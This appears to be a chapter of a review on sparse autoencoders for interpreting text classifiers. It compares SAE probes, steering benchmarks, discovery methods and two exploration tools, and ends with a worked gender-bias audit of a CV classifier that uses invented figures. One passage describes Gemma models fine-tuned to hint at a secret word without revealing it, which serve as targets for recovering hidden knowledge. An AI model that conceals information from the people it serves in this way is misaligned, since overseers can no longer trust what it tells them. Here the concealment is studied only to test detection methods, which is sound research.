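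A developer may have thousands of concepts and not know which ones matter. They can't follow up on a concept they can't read, but a misleading one may take only an hour to rule out, because they can test it by running the model on a few edited texts. When descriptions of Claude's activations kept mentioning Russian, for example, Anthropic's researchers followed up by searching the training data. An unfaithful concept does more harm once the developer retrains the model or deletes data because of it.

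An auditor may wrongly report a cue that the classifier represents but doesn't use, or wrongly clear a classifier because the concepts left out a cue that it does use. An unreadable concept mostly means extra work for the auditor, unless it has a large effect on the output, in which case nobody can rule out that it is the forbidden cue.

An analyst who wants to know which headlines attract readers uses the language model only as a tool. A concept is useful to this analyst if headlines containing it get more clicks, whether or not the model itself relies on it.

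A rejected applicant usually can't check whether an explanation of the decision is true. A clear but false explanation could persuade them to drop a justified complaint, whereas an unreadable one will at least make them ask again. A concept's average importance over all applicants is not enough to explain one person's rejection, because the concept may have played no part in that decision. To check this, someone with access to the model has to remove the relevant words from that person's application and run the model again.

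### When the user can already name the concept

An auditor who has to check for gender or age already knows which concept to look for. They can search an SAE for a matching concept or train a probe on the activations of labelled texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The SAE probe was a logistic regression on up to 128 SAE concepts, chosen because their average activations differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were five standard types of classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

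Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would improve a practitioner's results. They picked whichever method did best on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the results on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. They had expected SAEs to help more when data are poor, but found no meaningful improvement with very few training examples, very unequal classes or randomly flipped labels. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

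The readable concepts helped explain some of these failures. For example, the SAE probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight concepts, including one about scientific experiments. Keeping only the concept that an LLM ranked as most relevant raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But simpler methods gave similar results to SAEs when the researchers looked for spurious correlations and faulty datasets.

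The weak performance in detection is understandable because an SAE computes its codes from the activation. These can't contain information that the activation lacks, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the codes lose some of the information it has.

Steering, or editing activations so that the output expresses a chosen concept, gave similar results. Few auditors need to steer a model, but steering shows whether a concept has the effect its label suggests. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concept labels for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. An LLM judge rated each steered response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes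 the score 0.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs also did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average activation of texts with it. Wu and colleagues computed these averages from only 72 texts of each kind.

### Were the labels to blame?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that these results understate what SAEs can do. They labeled the concepts using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, instead of asking an LLM for labels. For example, they labeled a concept "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and seldom active in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each one.

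With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but prompting still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen had filtered out concepts with little direct effect on the output. Removing this filter made only a modest difference, so selecting influential concepts does not fully explain the match between labels and effects.

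The comparison with LoRA is biased in favor of SAEs because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's own concepts, most of which have more complex labels than a tag such as "baseball". Prompting also improved with the simpler labels, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches, so they tested concepts that the SAE was known to contain. An auditor needs a particular concept, which the SAE may not have learned.

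In 2026, SAEs again did badly with AxBench's original labels. Balasubramanian and Feizi took ten of the labelled concepts and tested how well each one's activation identified texts that fit its label. The average AUC was 0.704. HARP, their retrieval agent, reached 0.892 using directions it computed from 25 example sentences per concept. In steering, HARP scored 0.20 out of 2 and the SAE 0.02, so both did poorly. HARP's directions in this test were differences of means, so its success had little to do with retrieval and is consistent with what Wu and colleagues had found.

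When the auditor can name the cue, the sensible starting point is a direction or probe trained on examples, along with edited texts.

### When nobody has named the concept

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they concern only one kind of task, in which a person supplies the concept and the method acts on it. They think SAEs are better suited to tasks in which the concept is the answer. Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a method that the same team developed for finding out what in a text predicts some outcome, such as a headline's engagement or a speaker's party:

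1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, which are vectors that summarise whole passages.
2. Select the SAE concepts that best predict the outcome.
3. Have an LLM describe each selected concept, which turns it into a hypothesis such as "headlines about protests get more engagement".

The HypotheSAEs paper reports that its method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking an LLM directly, and that raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

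An unreliable concept is less of a problem for discovery than for detection. Suppose a "surprise" concept is active on only 60% of surprising headlines. It would make a poor detector, but once the analyst has the idea, people or an LLM can label surprise in every headline. The analyst can then test the labels against the click counts without using the SAE. This test will expose a false hypothesis, but it won't recover a concept that the SAE never learned. For an auditor, it shows only that texts with the concept get different outputs, not that the classifier uses the concept.

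Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs in hiring audits. Earlier audits tested specific demographic cues, while an SAE might reveal cues that nobody thought to test. They report no hiring audit of their own.

HARP also beat SAEs at discovery, which complicates the argument. It found more of the main concepts in bills and encyclopaedia paragraphs, and it was better at recovering secrets. Balasubramanian and Feizi used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and tried to work out the word from the activations alone. The SAE's guess was correct or closely related 51% of the time, compared with 73% for HARP and 80% for the activation oracle. In a second test, the model had been trained to assume that the user was a man or a woman. HARP identified which in 94% of cases and the SAE in 72%. The SAE would have done no better than chance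 if the researchers hadn't first discarded every label that didn't mention gender.

These tests show that an SAE is not the only way to look for unknown concepts, and that a ready-made, general-purpose SAE may be a poor choice. Balasubramanian and Feizi used one of these, as most people would, so their tests don't refute the case for HypotheSAEs, which trains a new SAE on the texts under study.

### Two tools and the people who tried them

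SAEfarer, the tool presented in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, suits the developer's job because it starts from a classifier's errors. In the paper's example, a BERT classifier sorts AG News articles by topic, and the SAE has 6,144 concepts, eight of which are active on each token. For each concept, SAEfarer compares the predicted and correct topics of the articles in which the concept is active, so the user can rank concepts by how often a particular mistake occurs in those articles. If a concept is active in 200 articles, and the classifier files 30 of them under Business when they belong under Sci/Tech, the concept's score for that mistake is 15%.

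One concept in the example responds to sports statistics and is associated with correct Sports predictions. Another is associated with articles labeled Sci/Tech that the classifier predicted were Business. Some people who tried the tool thought such confusions looked reasonable, but they saw only short snippets, so they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the dataset label was wrong. The ranking also gives weak and strong activations equal weight. For example, a concept that responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle is weakly active on the verb "shuttled" and on the USS Enterprise, and articles containing these count towards its error rate.

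The developers tested SAEfarer with five PhD students who already knew about SAEs. After some practice, each student explored the news classifier for 30 minutes. They gave the tool an average score of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". The students wanted to read whole articles and to examine several concepts together, and one said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". The study didn't measure whether the students found the real causes of the errors. The rankings couldn't have established causes because they are based on correlations.

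*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for exploring SAE concepts in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers with 16,384 concepts each. The user types in a concept, and the tool compares it with the SAE concepts' automatic labels, suggests which layer to look at and displays the concepts on a map. The user can then enter their own sentences to see whether they activate a concept, and strengthen or weaken the concept to see how the model's output changes.

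In one demonstration, a user searched for "plant" and found a concept labelled as referring to plants and related topics. One of the texts that strongly activated it used the word to mean a factory, so the concept partly tracked the word itself. Strengthening the concept made the model write more about vegetation when continuing a sentence about a garden. In another demonstration, the user compared two concepts related to superheroes and found that one responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules. These cases show why a user should test a label before relying on it. Auditors also face a risk, because a search through labels will miss any concept whose label is wrong.

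Twelve computer science students tested ConceptViz. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs. They had 20 minutes to find the concept most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to find and check a concept on a subject of their choice. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. The students liked ConceptViz, but the study reports no success rates, times or comparison with another tool, so it doesn't show that ConceptViz helped them reach correct conclusions. Hase and Bansal found that ratings didn't predict usefulness, so the high ratings should be interpreted with caution.

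Neither study included domain experts or lay users, and both teams name this as a limitation. Sun and colleagues did test ECO-Concept on people from an online survey platform, but those participants predicted the classification of beer reviews and news articles. A recruiter checking a hiring model, or an applicant it rejected, has different knowledge and much more at stake.

### A worked audit of a CV classifier

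Suppose a company uses a fine-tuned BERT classifier to sort CVs into "invite" and "reject". An auditor has to find out whether the classifier disadvantages women for reasons other than their qualifications. The auditor has the model, 20,000 past CVs and the applicants' self-reported genders. The numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor starts with the most obvious cue, the applicant's first name. Swapping male and female first names in 1,000 CVs changes six decisions, and swapping names of the same gender changes five, so there is no sign that the classifier relies on first names. Yet women's logits for "invite" are on average 0.47 lower than men's. The difference could come from relevant experience or from a cue that nobody has listed, so the auditor has good reason to look for concepts without naming them first.

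**Extraction.** The auditor can't change the classifier, which rules out NMF, so they choose an SAE, the top-ranked method in the ConSim replication on unmodified classifiers. They train three SAEs from different random seeds on the activations just before the final linear step. They analyse one and mark which of its 300 concepts recur in the other two, because a finding shouldn't depend on the seed.

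**Preservation.** Before looking at any results, the auditor decides that predictions from the rebuilt activations must match the classifier's original predictions on at least 95% of CVs, for men and women separately. They match on 97% of men's CVs and 96% of women's, compared with 81% for an SAE with random directions.

**Importance.** Because the last step is linear, the auditor can split the gap in scores exactly between the concepts:

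contribution to the gap = (women's average code − men's average code) × weight

The weight is how much one unit of the concept adds to the score for "invite".

| Concept | Women's average code | Men's average code | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career breaks | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.8 | −0.32 |
| No clear label | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.8 | −0.12 |
| Leading a team | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
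| Voluntary work | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.3 | −0.06 |
| All others | – | – | – | +0.13 |
| Total | | | | −0.46 |

The total is close to the real gap of 0.47, so the SAE has lost little of what separates the two groups. All four concepts in the table recur in the other SAEs.

**Readability.** Five recruiters take an intruder test with 12 questions per concept, using passages with both weak and strong activations. They find the intruder in 51 of 60 questions (85%) for the career-break concept, but in only 14 of 60 (23%) for the concept without a clear label. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

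The auditor takes rejected CVs in which the career-break concept is active and removes its direction from the activations. This turns 12% of the rejections into invitations, compared with 2% for equally large edits along other SAE directions. Since ablation can create activations that no real CV would produce, the auditor also deletes the sentence about the break from 500 rejected CVs and reruns the original classifier. It invites 55 of these applicants, compared with six when the auditor deletes a different sentence of similar length. Removing the unlabelled concept turns 7% of rejections into invitations, so the classifier seems to use that concept too.

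The auditor accepts the concept set as evidence that the classifier penalises career breaks, because readers recognise the concept and tests with the edited CVs confirm its effect on the original classifier without relying on the SAE. Employment law determines whether the company may count career breaks against applicants.

The auditor will not use the same set of concepts to certify that the classifier uses no other stand-in for gender, because five recruiters could not recognise the concept that contributes second most to the gap, and that concept changes decisions. The auditor can try other kinds of label or extract concepts from an earlier layer, but will not certify the classifier until someone can say what that concept responds to.
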